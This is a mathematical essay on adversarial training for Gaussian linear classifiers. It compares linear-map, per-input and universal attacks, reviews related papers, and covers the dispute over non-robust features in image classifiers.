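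The gain and the cost both have simple formulas. Let $m_i$ be the scalings of the best map against the robust model, here 1/8 and 4/5. Each robust standard deviation is $1+m_i$ times the true one. Compared with the clean loss of the standard model, the attacked loss of the robust model is higher by

$$\sum_i \log(1+m_i),$$

which is 0.71 in the example, and its clean loss is higher by

$$\sum_i\left[\log(1+m_i) - \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+m_i)^2}\right)\right].$$

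For a very small budget, robust training lowers the loss under attack and raises the loss on clean data by almost equal amounts, about 0.0004 each at $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$. The trade-off improves as the budget grows, because the standard model's loss under attack eventually rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, while the robust model's rises only with the logarithm of $\varepsilon^2$. At a budget of 2,000, the adversary's best linear map raises the standard model's loss to 54.4 and the robust model's to only 8.5, but the robust model's loss on clean data is 2.2 higher than the standard model's.

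### Vulnerability and the shape of the cloud

How much the standard model suffers depends on the variances. By Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues, in its corrected form, an attacker who pays a fixed price does the least damage to a round cloud, among clouds with the same total variance. Their proof sets the derivatives with respect to the variances equal to each other and finds that only equal variances satisfy this. That makes the round cloud a stationary point, which could still be a maximum. The missing step is short. Each axis contributes

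$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2$$

to the damage, where $\sigma_i$ is its variance and $C$ the price, and this is a convex function of $\sigma_i$ wherever $C\sigma_i > 1$. A stationary point of a convex function is a minimum.

With a fixed budget, the lower limit is the damage from a uniform stretch. For a total variance of $k$, it is

$$\frac d2\left[\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt k}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

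In the running example, this accounts for 0.60 of the 1.32 that the best map achieves. The rest comes from the mismatch between the data's geometry and the Euclidean budget.

The robust model's loss rises by only 0.45 under attack, which is less than this limit because the limit applies to models with the true covariance. The robust model overestimates the variances, so its quadratic term averages 0.55 on clean data instead of 1, and stretching the inputs adds less to the loss. In general, its loss rises by $\frac12\sum_i(1 - a_i/s_i)$, where $a_i$ is the true variance and $s_i$ the robust one. This never exceeds $d/2$, however large the budget. The drawback is that the larger variances also increase the log-determinant term of the loss for every input, attacked or not.

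### Gradients that point towards the other class

Robust training also changes the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive. For a neural network, this direction is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Tsipras and colleagues had observed that, in robust networks, these gradients look more meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation in their Theorem 3. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every input and points along the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The line between the two class means points along $\mu$. Theorem 3 concerns the cosine of the angle between them for the least favourable $\mu$, which is

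$$\min_\mu \frac{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{\|\mu\|\,\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|} = \frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $\Sigma$. The expression equals 1 for a round cloud and falls as $\kappa$ grows. Robust training lowers $\kappa$, so it raises the worst-case cosine, unless the cloud is already round. In the running example, $\kappa$ falls from 10.24 to 4 and the cosine rises from 0.57 to 0.80. The corresponding angles are 55° and 37°.

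The least favourable mean for the standard model is $(16, 5)$, one standard deviation along each axis, so both features are equally informative. The standard weights are $(0.0625, 0.2)$, which make the classifier about three times as sensitive to the second feature, although the classes are about three times as far apart in the first. The robust model's weights for the same mean are $(0.049, 0.062)$, and the cosine between these weights and the mean is 0.83.

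Theorem 3 compares only worst cases, and the two models have different ones. A stronger statement is true: the cosine rises for every mean that has components along axes of different variance. To see this, let $p_i$ be the share of the squared length of $\mu$ that lies along axis $i$, and let $u_i = 1/s_i$. The squared cosine is then

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i p_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i u_i^2},$$

so it depends on how unequal the inverse variances are. Robust training keeps their order but shrinks the largest ones by the largest factor. Rescale the new values $v_i$ so that they have the same average as the old ones. The small values have then gone up and the large ones down, by amounts that cancel on average. Since $u_i^2 - v_i^2 = (u_i - v_i)(u_i + v_i)$, the decreases count for more in the squares than the increases do. The denominator falls, and the cosine rises.

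An attacker who wants to change a label moves inputs along the gradient. This mostly changes the second feature when the target is the standard model, but moves inputs more directly towards the other class when it is the robust model. That fits the observation about neural networks, although a result for a constant gradient and two Gaussian clouds doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in them.

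### Accuracy under a per-input attack

So far the measure has been the mean loss, but people who use a classifier usually care about how often it is right. The usual test is a per-input attack of fixed length, and a linear classifier's accuracy under this attack has an exact formula.

A classifier with weights $w$ is right when $w^\top x > 0$, where $x$ is again the input multiplied by its label. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can lower $w^\top x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, which it does by pointing directly against $w$. The attack therefore succeeds when $w^\top x$ is no larger than $\varepsilon\|w\|$. For Gaussian classes, $w^\top x$ is normal with mean $w^\top\mu^*$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma^*w$, so the accuracy under attack is

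$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu^* - \varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma^*w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the clean accuracy.

With class mean $(16, 5)$ and the same $\varepsilon \approx 4.47$ as before, the standard model classifies 92.1% of inputs correctly when they are clean and 77.4% under attack. Robust training lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, to 90.2%, and raises accuracy under attack by 3.6 points, to 81.0%.

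Is 81.0% good? The best weights are those that maximise the fraction inside $\Phi$. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\mu^* - \varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|} = c\,\Sigma^* w,$$

where $c$ is a positive number. Only the direction of $w$ affects the accuracy, so we can choose its length to make $c = 1$. With $\tau = \varepsilon/\|w\|$, the solution is

$$w = (\Sigma^* + \tau I)^{-1}\mu^*, \qquad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma^* + \tau I)^{-1}\mu^*\big\| = \varepsilon .$$

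The left side of the equation for $\tau$ rises from zero to $\|\mu^*\|$, so the equation has exactly one solution when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\|\mu^*\|$. A stronger attacker could move each class mean onto or past the decision boundary, and no classifier would then do better than guessing.

With $\delta = \tau w$, a vector of length $\varepsilon$, the solution becomes $w = \Sigma^{*-1}(\mu^* - \delta)$. These are the weights the standard model would have if the attacker had already moved the class means closer together. For the mean $(16, 5)$, the shift is $(2.8, 3.4)$, which leaves a mean of about $(13.2, 1.6)$ and little of the evidence in the second feature.

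Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the same direction and the same equation for $\tau$, and states that no classifier of any kind, linear or not, does better under this attack. Kumano does not claim the formula as new and credits closely related results to Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal in 2019 and to Dan, Wei and Ravikumar in 2020. The paper also shows that the same weights minimise

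$$\tfrac12\,w^\top\Sigma^*w - w^\top\mu^* + \tfrac\tau2\|w\|^2 .$$

Without the last term, the minimum is at the standard weights. The last term is ordinary $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights. It makes sense here because the damage an attacker can do is proportional to the length of the weight vector.

### The robust covariance ignores the mean

For the mean $(16, 5)$, the best possible accuracy under attack is 81.0%, so the robust model is practically optimal. It does worse with other means. The figures below are percentages of correct labels, first on clean data and then under attack, for the same covariance and $\varepsilon$.

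| Class mean | Standard model | Robust model | Best direction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 0) | 84.1 / 76.4 | 84.1 / 76.4 | 84.1 / 76.4 |
| (16, 5) | 92.1 / 77.4 | 90.2 / 81.0 | 90.1 / 81.0 |
| (16, 10) | 98.7 / 92.3 | 97.8 / 92.3 | 98.5 / 92.9 |
| (16, 15) | 99.9 / 99.0 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.9 / 99.0 |

With the mean $(16, 10)$, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and does not improve accuracy under attack. With $(16, 15)$, it raises the error rate under attack from 1.05% to 1.30%. Yet the losses at the start of this section are the same in all four rows, because they depend on deviations from the class mean, not on the mean itself. The same fall in attacked loss, from 6.70 to 6.09, can therefore accompany a 3.6-point gain in accuracy under attack, no gain, or a small drop.

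The robust covariance depends only on $\Sigma^*$ and the budget, so it adds 68 to the variance of the first feature and 56 to that of the second, whatever the mean. The best direction adds the same $\tau$ to both variances, and $\tau$ depends on the mean: it is 55 for $(16, 5)$, 19 for $(16, 10)$ and 10 for $(16, 15)$. When the classes are 30 units apart in the second feature, an attacker who can move inputs by 4.47 poses little threat to that feature, and a learner that gives it less weight loses good evidence. The linear-map adversary stretches the second feature by the same amount however far apart the classes are, because stretching raises the likelihood loss whether or not any label changes.

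For small budgets, one can compare the two directly. The robust model adds about $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{*-1})}$ to every variance, and the best direction adds about $\varepsilon/\|\Sigma^{*-1}\mu^*\|$. These agree only when

$$\|\Sigma^{*-1}\mu^*\| = \tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{*-1})} ,$$

for instance when the mean is half a standard deviation from zero along every axis. With classes farther apart than that, the robust model overcorrects.

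This comparison favours a much simpler method, which is to add random noise of variance $\tau$ to every feature of the training data. The covariance becomes $\Sigma^* + \tau I$, which gives exactly the best direction if the noise has the right strength. With the same average budget of 20, noise adds only 10 to each variance, and the model has an attacked loss of 6.36, compared with 6.09 for the robust model. However, its accuracy under the per-input attack is 79.4% for the mean $(16, 5)$, 92.8% for $(16, 10)$ and 99.0% for $(16, 15)$, which beats the robust model in the last two cases. With a noise variance of 55, it would match the optimum in the first case as well. A learner can find the right strength by trying several and measuring the accuracy under attack.

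Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that the classifier should not depend heavily on features whose natural scale is very different from the attacker's. The strength of the adversary sets the weight of this prior relative to the data. On this reading, the table shows that the prior helps when the thin feature is about as informative as the wide one, and hurts when the thin feature separates the classes so well that the attack can't undo the separation. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that their robust model is the most accurate one under attack.

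### Does robustness always cost accuracy?

In the Gaussian problem, every direction other than that of the standard weights is less accurate on clean data, so a trade-off is unavoidable whenever the best direction under attack is different. This happens exactly when the mean has components along axes with different variances. If all variances are equal, or if the mean lies along one axis, as in the first row of the table, adding $\tau$ changes only the length of the weight vector, so the standard model is already optimal under attack.

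More data does not remove the trade-off. Kumano proves this for a simplified linear form of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network receives labelled clean examples of a new classification task in its prompt and must label one more input, which an attacker may have perturbed. Its parameters stay fixed, so it must work out the task from the examples. Each task has two Gaussian classes with a new random orientation, but the variances are the same across tasks. If the network was trained with attacks, its accuracy under attack on new tasks approaches the best possible as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow, whereas training without attacks leaves a gap even with unlimited data, under the same condition of unequal variances.

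Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, training with attacks raised the accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered the clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, the accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and the clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The gains under attack are far larger than the spread between repeated runs, but the drop in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is about as large as that spread, so the true drop may be smaller or larger.

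Data with a different structure can avoid the trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which many classifiers are perfectly accurate on clean data, and one of them is also perfectly robust. Standard training finds an accurate classifier that is not robust, and only robust training finds the one that is both. The two Gaussian clouds always overlap, so there are no perfectly accurate classifiers for robust training to choose among.

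*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) separates the directions in which robust training lowers accuracy from those in which it doesn't. The paper studies linear classifiers trained on limited data. The inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and a hidden linear rule with some noise assigns the labels. The number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, which allows exact formulas for the error. The paper splits the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. For the mean $(16, 5)$ in the running example, robust training raises the clean error from 7.9% to 9.8% and lowers the boundary error from 14.7% to 9.2%.

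If the attacker concentrates on directions unrelated to the hidden rule, strong enough training against the attack removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy, because the learner stops using irrelevant features. If the attack includes the direction of the hidden rule, the clean error rises as the boundary error falls, and some intermediate training strength is best. The first case never occurs in the Gaussian problem, because a learner that knows the distribution and has uncorrelated features already gives zero weight to any feature whose class means coincide. Useless features get weight only when the learner has to estimate the distribution from a sample.

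Tanner and colleagues also find that if all features have equal variance and equal exposure to the attack, the effect of training against attacks on error vanishes as data become plentiful, shrinking at least as fast as $d/n$. With two types of feature, the choice of which to defend still matters when data are plentiful. Shifting protection towards the less robust type raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error, and for weak attacks the total error always falls. Protecting all features equally also works well, because the same perturbation has a larger effect on a feature with small variance.

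### Adversarial training and regularisation

For known Gaussian classes, a penalty on the weights can have the same effect as training against attacks, because the best direction under attack is the solution of a regularised problem. Tanner and colleagues find that the two differ when data is limited. They tuned an $\ell_2$ penalty for the lowest clean error, and the result still depended on the strength of the attack used in training.

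The reason lies in where the penalty enters. For a linear classifier, training against a Euclidean attack means minimising the sum of

$$g\big(w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|\big)$$

over the training examples, where $g$ is a decreasing loss function such as the logistic loss. The length of $w$ appears inside the loss of each example. An example far on the right side of the boundary contributes almost no penalty, and one near the boundary contributes a lot, so the effective penalty depends on the data. For weak attacks, Tanner and colleagues approximate it by two separate terms, one proportional to the length of $w$ and one to its square. In their simulations the approximation roughly reproduced the learning curves of true adversarial training, although it was less stable numerically.

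The choice of penalty on the weights depends on the norm that limits the attacker. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) combined adversarial training with several such penalties. The natural candidate is the dual norm, which measures how much the worst allowed perturbation can change $w^\top x$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, as in the common 8/255 rule for images, the largest change is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual is the $\ell_1$ norm.

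Vilucchio and colleagues found that, with each penalty tuned to its best strength, the $\ell_1$ penalty beat the $\ell_2$ penalty against such attacks when the attack was strong and data were scarce. Without an attack, $\ell_2$ is better for Gaussian data. They also tried penalties of the form $\sum_i|w_i|^r$ with as many examples as features, and the best exponent $r$ fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack became stronger. When the attacker's norm weighted the features unequally, penalising the weights in the dual norm gave the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with the attacker's budget.

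These results are for linear classifiers trained with an explicit penalty on Gaussian inputs. Neural networks are usually regularised less visibly, for example by the choice of optimiser and when training stops. The authors argue that such choices should therefore matter more in robust training than in ordinary training, but they did not test this on deep networks.

### Attacks that change the right answer

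Everything above counts an attack as successful if it changes a correct prediction, but an attack can also change which prediction is correct. In the running example with mean $(16, 5)$, shifting an input by 4.47 in the second feature changes the true odds between the classes by a factor of six, so a classifier that changes its prediction after such a shift may be correct to do so.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the score behind the true label unchanged. In the Gaussian problem, this score is $x^\top\Sigma^{*-1}\mu^*$, with $x$ before multiplication by its label, and it determines the exact probability of each class. A consistent attack can therefore only move inputs at right angles to $\Sigma^{*-1}\mu^*$.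 Let $w_\perp$ be the part of the model's weight vector that is perpendicular to this direction. For Euclidean attacks, their condition says that a consistent attack on $x$ exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\| \ge |w^\top x| .$$

For the standard model, $w_\perp$ is zero, so no consistent attack exists. All of its 14.7 points of boundary error come from attacks that alter the true class probabilities. The robust model's weights have a perpendicular part, and consistent attacks lower its accuracy from 90.2% to 87.4%. By this measure, robust training made the model worse, both on clean data and under attack.

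The two measures disagree because they use different standards to decide which changes to an input should leave its class the same. Ilyas and colleagues rely on human judgment, and treat a non-robust feature as real evidence that people do not see, while the consistent measure relies on the data distribution. For a photograph of a panda, most people would side with Ilyas and colleagues, because the animal in the picture does not change with the pixels. In the Gaussian problem nobody looks at the inputs, so the distribution is the only basis for deciding whether a shift of 4.47 leaves the class the same. The consistent measure is also strict, since it excludes any perturbation that alters the class probabilities, even if the more likely class stays the same. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro therefore treat it as a lower bound on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, with the usual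 error under attack as the upper bound.

### When the robust feature is the misleading one

Robust training moves weight from thin features to wide ones. Whether this helps on new data depends on which of them still predicts the label. Suppose both features predict the label in the training data, with mean $(16, 5)$, but the first is just the background of a photograph. In later images the backgrounds are swapped, so the mean becomes $(-16, 5)$. The standard model then classifies 50% of the images correctly and the robust model 28.5%. If the second feature is the background instead, and it reverses, the standard model still gets 50% but the robust model gets 71.5%.

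Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a less extreme version, in which the misleading feature agrees with the label for most but not all of the training data. To keep the mathematics tractable, they replace adversarial training with a procedure that fits one classifier to clean data, uses it to perturb every training example, and fits a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then test the second classifier on data in which the misleading feature is uninformative.

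Earlier work found that adversarial training makes models rely more on misleading features and so lowers accuracy after such a change in the data. Wang and colleagues confirm this in many cases but also find exceptions. If the misleading feature agrees with the label only moderately often, perturbations that change every feature by the same amount reduce the model's reliance on it. If it agrees very often, they do so only when the genuine feature separates the classes more clearly than the misleading one, as measured by the squared Mahalanobis distance $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ for each feature. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, showed the same patterns in experiments on synthetic Gaussian data.

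## How the linear adversary differs from attacks chosen for each input

An average budget is looser than a limit on every input, and against a Gaussian likelihood the linear-map adversary uses this freedom to do more damage. Take a single feature with variance 1 and attack the standard model. The per-input attack moves every input a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the mean. The best linear map multiplies every deviation by $1+\varepsilon$, which has the same mean squared displacement. The mean loss rises by

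$$0.80\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2 \;\;\text{(per-input attack)}, \qquad \varepsilon + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2 \;\;\text{(linear map)}.$$

Moving an input outwards by $r$ raises its loss by $r|v| + r^2/2$, so the same displacement raises the loss more for inputs that are already far out. The linear map moves those inputs farthest. The per-input attack moves all inputs equally and so gains only $\varepsilon$ times the mean of $|v|$, which is 0.80 for a standard normal variable.

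The per-input attack, though, does more damage to the 68% of inputs within one standard deviation of the mean. The linear map does more damage on average only because it moves the remaining 32% farther than $\varepsilon$.

In the running example, the variances are 256 and 25 and the squared budget is 20. The per-input attack raises the standard model's mean loss by 1.14, and the linear map raises it by 1.32. No function within the average budget causes a higher mean loss than the best linear map, under which the robust model's loss is 6.09. Its mean loss is therefore at most 6.09 when an attacker moves each input by up to 4.47.

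Training against the linear map is somewhat more conservative than the per-input attack requires. With one feature of variance 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the learner arrives at a variance of 2.25, compared with 2.05 if it were trained against the per-input attack.

### When high dimension closes the gap

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the difference between the two problems vanishes exponentially fast as the number of features $d$ grows. They are right that it vanishes for a round cloud. If all variances are 1, the linear map gains $\varepsilon\sqrt d + \varepsilon^2/2$, and the gain from the per-input attack has the same formula with the mean length of $v$ in place of $\sqrt d$. That length is 89% of $\sqrt d$ for two features, 97.5% for ten and 99.75% for a hundred.

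Other shapes need an extra condition. Let $b_i$ be the part of the squared budget that the map spends on axis $i$. An input's squared displacement is then $\sum_i b_i z_i^2$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is $\sum_i b_i = \varepsilon^2$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\sum_i b_i^2}$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac2N}, \qquad N = \frac{\left(\sum_i b_i\right)^2}{\sum_i b_i^2}.$$

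$N$ is an effective number of directions. It equals $d$ when all axes receive the same amount and is close to 1 when one axis receives nearly all of it. Displacements concentrate around $\varepsilon$ only if $N$ grows without limit, and adding features does not guarantee this growth.

At the robust solution, each axis's share of the mean squared displacement is inversely proportional to its robust variance. In the running example, the two axes receive 4 and 16, and $N$ is 1.47. The squared displacement has mean 20 and standard deviation 23, and the adversary moves about a third of all inputs farther than the per-input limit of 4.47.

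More features would not help if each new one were much wider than the last. With variances 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and a small budget, $N$ never exceeds 1.67, so the standard deviation of the squared displacement stays above its mean in any dimension. A cloud with a few wide axes and very many equally thin ones satisfies the condition, because the thin axes share the budget. A larger budget also helps somewhat, because it makes the robust variances more equal. In the running example, $N$ rises from 1.20 at a squared budget of 0.01 to 1.96 at 2,000, and its maximum possible value is 2.

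Ilyas and colleagues cite a concentration result by Laurent and Massart for weighted sums of this kind. Its bound is tight relative to the mean only when no single weight makes up much of the total. This is the missing condition, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the data.

### Stretching and shifting

The linear adversary also leaves the class mean unchanged, because it multiplies each input's deviation $v$ from that mean by a matrix, and the deviations average to zero. An attacker who wants to cause misclassifications does better by moving the mean. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the per-input attack that causes the most errors adds the same vector, $-\varepsilon w/\|w\|$, to every input after the input is multiplied by its label. No matrix acting on $v$ can produce this constant shift, because every matrix maps $v = 0$ to itself.

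This limits how much the linear-map adversary can reduce accuracy. The table gives the standard model's accuracy in the running example, with class mean $(16, 5)$, for the usual budget and a much larger one.

| Attack | $\varepsilon \approx 4.47$ | $\varepsilon = 15$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| One vector added to all inputs of both classes | 88% | 60% |
| Linear map that raises the loss most | 82% | 69% |
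| Linear map that causes most errors | 80% | 67% |
| Shift of each class towards the boundary | 77% | 21% |

At the smaller budget, the shift lowers accuracy by only a few points more than the linear maps do. At the larger budget, it moves both class means across the decision boundary, 9.5 units away, and makes most predictions wrong. A linear map cannot do this at any budget. More than half of each class stays on the correct side as long as the class means do, however much the map spreads the classes out.

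The learner also responds differently to the two attacks. Refitting the Gaussian model to data stretched by the linear adversary changes only its covariance, whereas refitting it to data shifted by a per-input attack changes only its mean. The most accurate weights under a per-input attack are those of a model with a shifted mean, which is one reason the robust covariance overcorrects for some class means.

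Letting the adversary add a fixed vector to its linear map would change nothing under the likelihood loss when the model has the right mean, since the best vector to add is zero. So the adversary stretches inputs instead of shifting them because of the loss, not because it can't shift them.

### Universal perturbations

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness to universal perturbations, in which an attacker adds the same vector to every image. Like the linear-map adversary, this attacker chooses once, knowing the distribution but not the inputs to come. A universal perturbation has $d$ entries to choose, compared with $d^2$ for a full matrix.

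Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) point out in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations are realistic in some physical settings, such as when an attacker puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera. An attacker who targets each input separately would have to compute a new perturbation for every frame.

They also put the risks in order. If both attackers choose from the same set of perturbations, and the set contains zero, then

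$$\text{clean loss} \;\le\; \text{loss under the best universal vector} \;\le\; \text{loss under per-input attack}.$$

The first inequality holds because the universal attacker may choose zero. The second holds because the per-input attacker may choose the same vector every time. The linear-map adversary does not fit in this ordering, because its perturbation size is limited on average rather than for each input. Imposing the per-input limit would rule out every nonzero matrix, since normally distributed inputs can lie arbitrarily far from their mean and any such matrix would move some of them farther than $\varepsilon$.

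In the table above, the universal vector is the weakest attack at the smaller budget because it pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it. At $\varepsilon = 15$ it becomes stronger than the linear maps, and the classifier then labels nearly all of one class correctly and most of the other incorrectly. A classifier with many classes has no such symmetry, and a single vector can push most classes across some boundary.

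Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute these vectors with linear algebra. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the output of a hidden layer by approximately $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian at image $x$. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix and use a version of the power method to find the $\delta$ that this matrix stretches most. If the Jacobian were the same for every image, as $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is for every input in the Gaussian problem, stacking would not change which $\delta$ is stretched most. For $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and Euclidean norms, that $\delta$ is a shift along the Gaussian's thinnest axis.

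The best vectors computed from 64 images changed the predicted class of 60% of 50,000 test images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. They changed each colour value by at most 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. Vectors computed for one network also worked on the others, sometimes better than the vectors computed for those networks. So the most damaging directions must have much in common across images, although these percentages count any change of label, including from a wrong label to the right one.

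Training against universal vectors directly takes a lot of computation, because finding one requires many images and the network changes at every step. Mummadi and colleagues therefore divide each training batch into small groups and compute one perturbation for each group. This is ordinary adversarial training when each group contains one image, and larger groups give a tighter upper bound on the universal risk. Their defended models lost at most 5% of their accuracy on clean data. The size of the universal perturbation needed for a successful attack rose about threefold for image classification and fivefold for labelling every pixel of street scenes.

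### One matrix for a neural network

The gradient of the Gaussian loss is $\Sigma^{-1}v$, a linear function of the deviation $v$, so a single matrix can match it for every input. A neural network's gradient depends on the input in more complicated ways. For small budgets, we can calculate how much this weakens each adversary.

Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g(x)^\top\delta$. The linear-map adversary sets $\delta = Mv$ and chooses $M$ to maximise the mean of $g^\top Mv$. By Lagrange multipliers, the optimal $Mv$ is proportional to $\hat g$, the best prediction of $g$ from a linear regression on $v$ without a constant term.

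| Adversary | Rise in mean loss for small $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| One vector for all inputs | $\varepsilon\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert$ |
| One matrix, average budget | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}$ |
| Per-input attack | $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert$ |
| Any function, average budget | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2}$ |

In the Gaussian problem, $\hat g$ equals $g$ and the matrix does as well as any function. In general, the matrix gains only from the part of the gradient that is linear in the deviation, which can be negligible. Suppose the input is one feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is $\cos(10x)$. The per-input attack gains about $6.4\,\varepsilon$, but the matrix gains almost nothing, because the harmful direction reverses every 0.31 units and the matrix pushes all inputs on the same side of the mean in the same direction.

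An image classifier lies somewhere between these cases. To find where, one could regress its input gradients on the deviations and measure how much of the gradients' squared length the regression explains. Without such a measurement, a network's robustness to the best linear map is weak evidence about its robustness to per-input attacks.

### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues used only per-input attacks in their experiments on networks. For their CIFAR-10 training sets, they perturbed each image separately, with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and a Euclidean limit of 0.5. These experiments are evidence for non-robust features in images, but they do not test the linear-map adversary.

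The relabelling experiment described at the beginning, with a fixed target for each class, gave 43.7% accuracy on the normal test set. A second version used a random target for each image, and accuracy rose to 63.3%. The same architecture reaches 95.3% with ordinary training. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with fixed targets, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with ordinary training.

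Fixed targets are a harder test than random ones. With random targets, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its new label, so a network can learn little from that content. With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" might visibly show a dog, and a network that learns to label dogs as cats will be wrong on normal images. The network trained with fixed targets gave 43.7% of test images their true label and only 16.2% the label it would have learned to associate with their visible content.

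As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of non-robust features. The result reversed, with only 5.8% of test images getting their true label and 65.5% getting the label that matched the visible content. The effect therefore appears only when the perturbations come from a network that uses non-robust features.

Another experiment removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, an unrelated image was altered until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer, and was then given the first image's label. A network trained on these altered images without attacks correctly classified 85.4% of clean test images and 21.9% of test images under attack at the limit of 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gives 0% and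 adversarial training gives 70.9%. Changing only the data therefore recovered less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

The Gaussian problem can reproduce the fixed-target result, but only with a shift. In the running example, suppose the attacker shifts each class by 15 units towards the boundary of the standard model, then swaps the labels. The shift is shorter than the distance of 16.8 from each class mean to the midpoint between the classes. A learner fitted to this data finds the weights $(-0.045, 0.373)$. The first weight is negative because the wide feature now points to the wrong class. The shift moved the thin feature across to the other class's side, so after the swap it still points to the right class, and the learner classifies 72% of clean inputs correctly. If the attacker instead uses the best linear map with the same budget and then swaps the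 labels, the means stay where they were, so the learner learns the classes backwards and gets only 14% right. The linear adversary in the appendix therefore cannot produce the effect that the appendix is meant to explain.

### The dispute over non-robust features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful information about the classes. He trained ten additional networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that made one target network choose the wrong class while the ten others kept choosing the right one. These perturbations fooled the target 99.3% of the time but made a newly trained network choose the same wrong class only 1.7% of the time, against 82.5% for standard ones. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets:

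| Perturbations | True label | Label matching visible content |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Euclidean limit | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard, maximum-norm limit | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum-norm limit | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the network learned almost nothing except the visible content. His Euclidean limit was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the 33.2% is not comparable with their 43.7%. The evidence for his claim is the comparison within each pair of rows.

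He also built a problem in which the data have no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels. This cannot happen in the Gaussian problem, where the learner is given the exact distribution.

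Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept these results. They claim that standard attacks change features that help with classification, so fixing bugs would not make models robust. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations support their explanation of transfer, because when a new network learns nothing from the perturbations, they also fail to fool it.

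This answer is sound for the main claim but weaker for the further claim that networks trained on the relabelled images rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. That was true in their own experiment and, by a small margin, in Nakkiran's with the Euclidean limit. With the maximum-norm limit, his network's predictions more often matched the visible content, even with standard perturbations.

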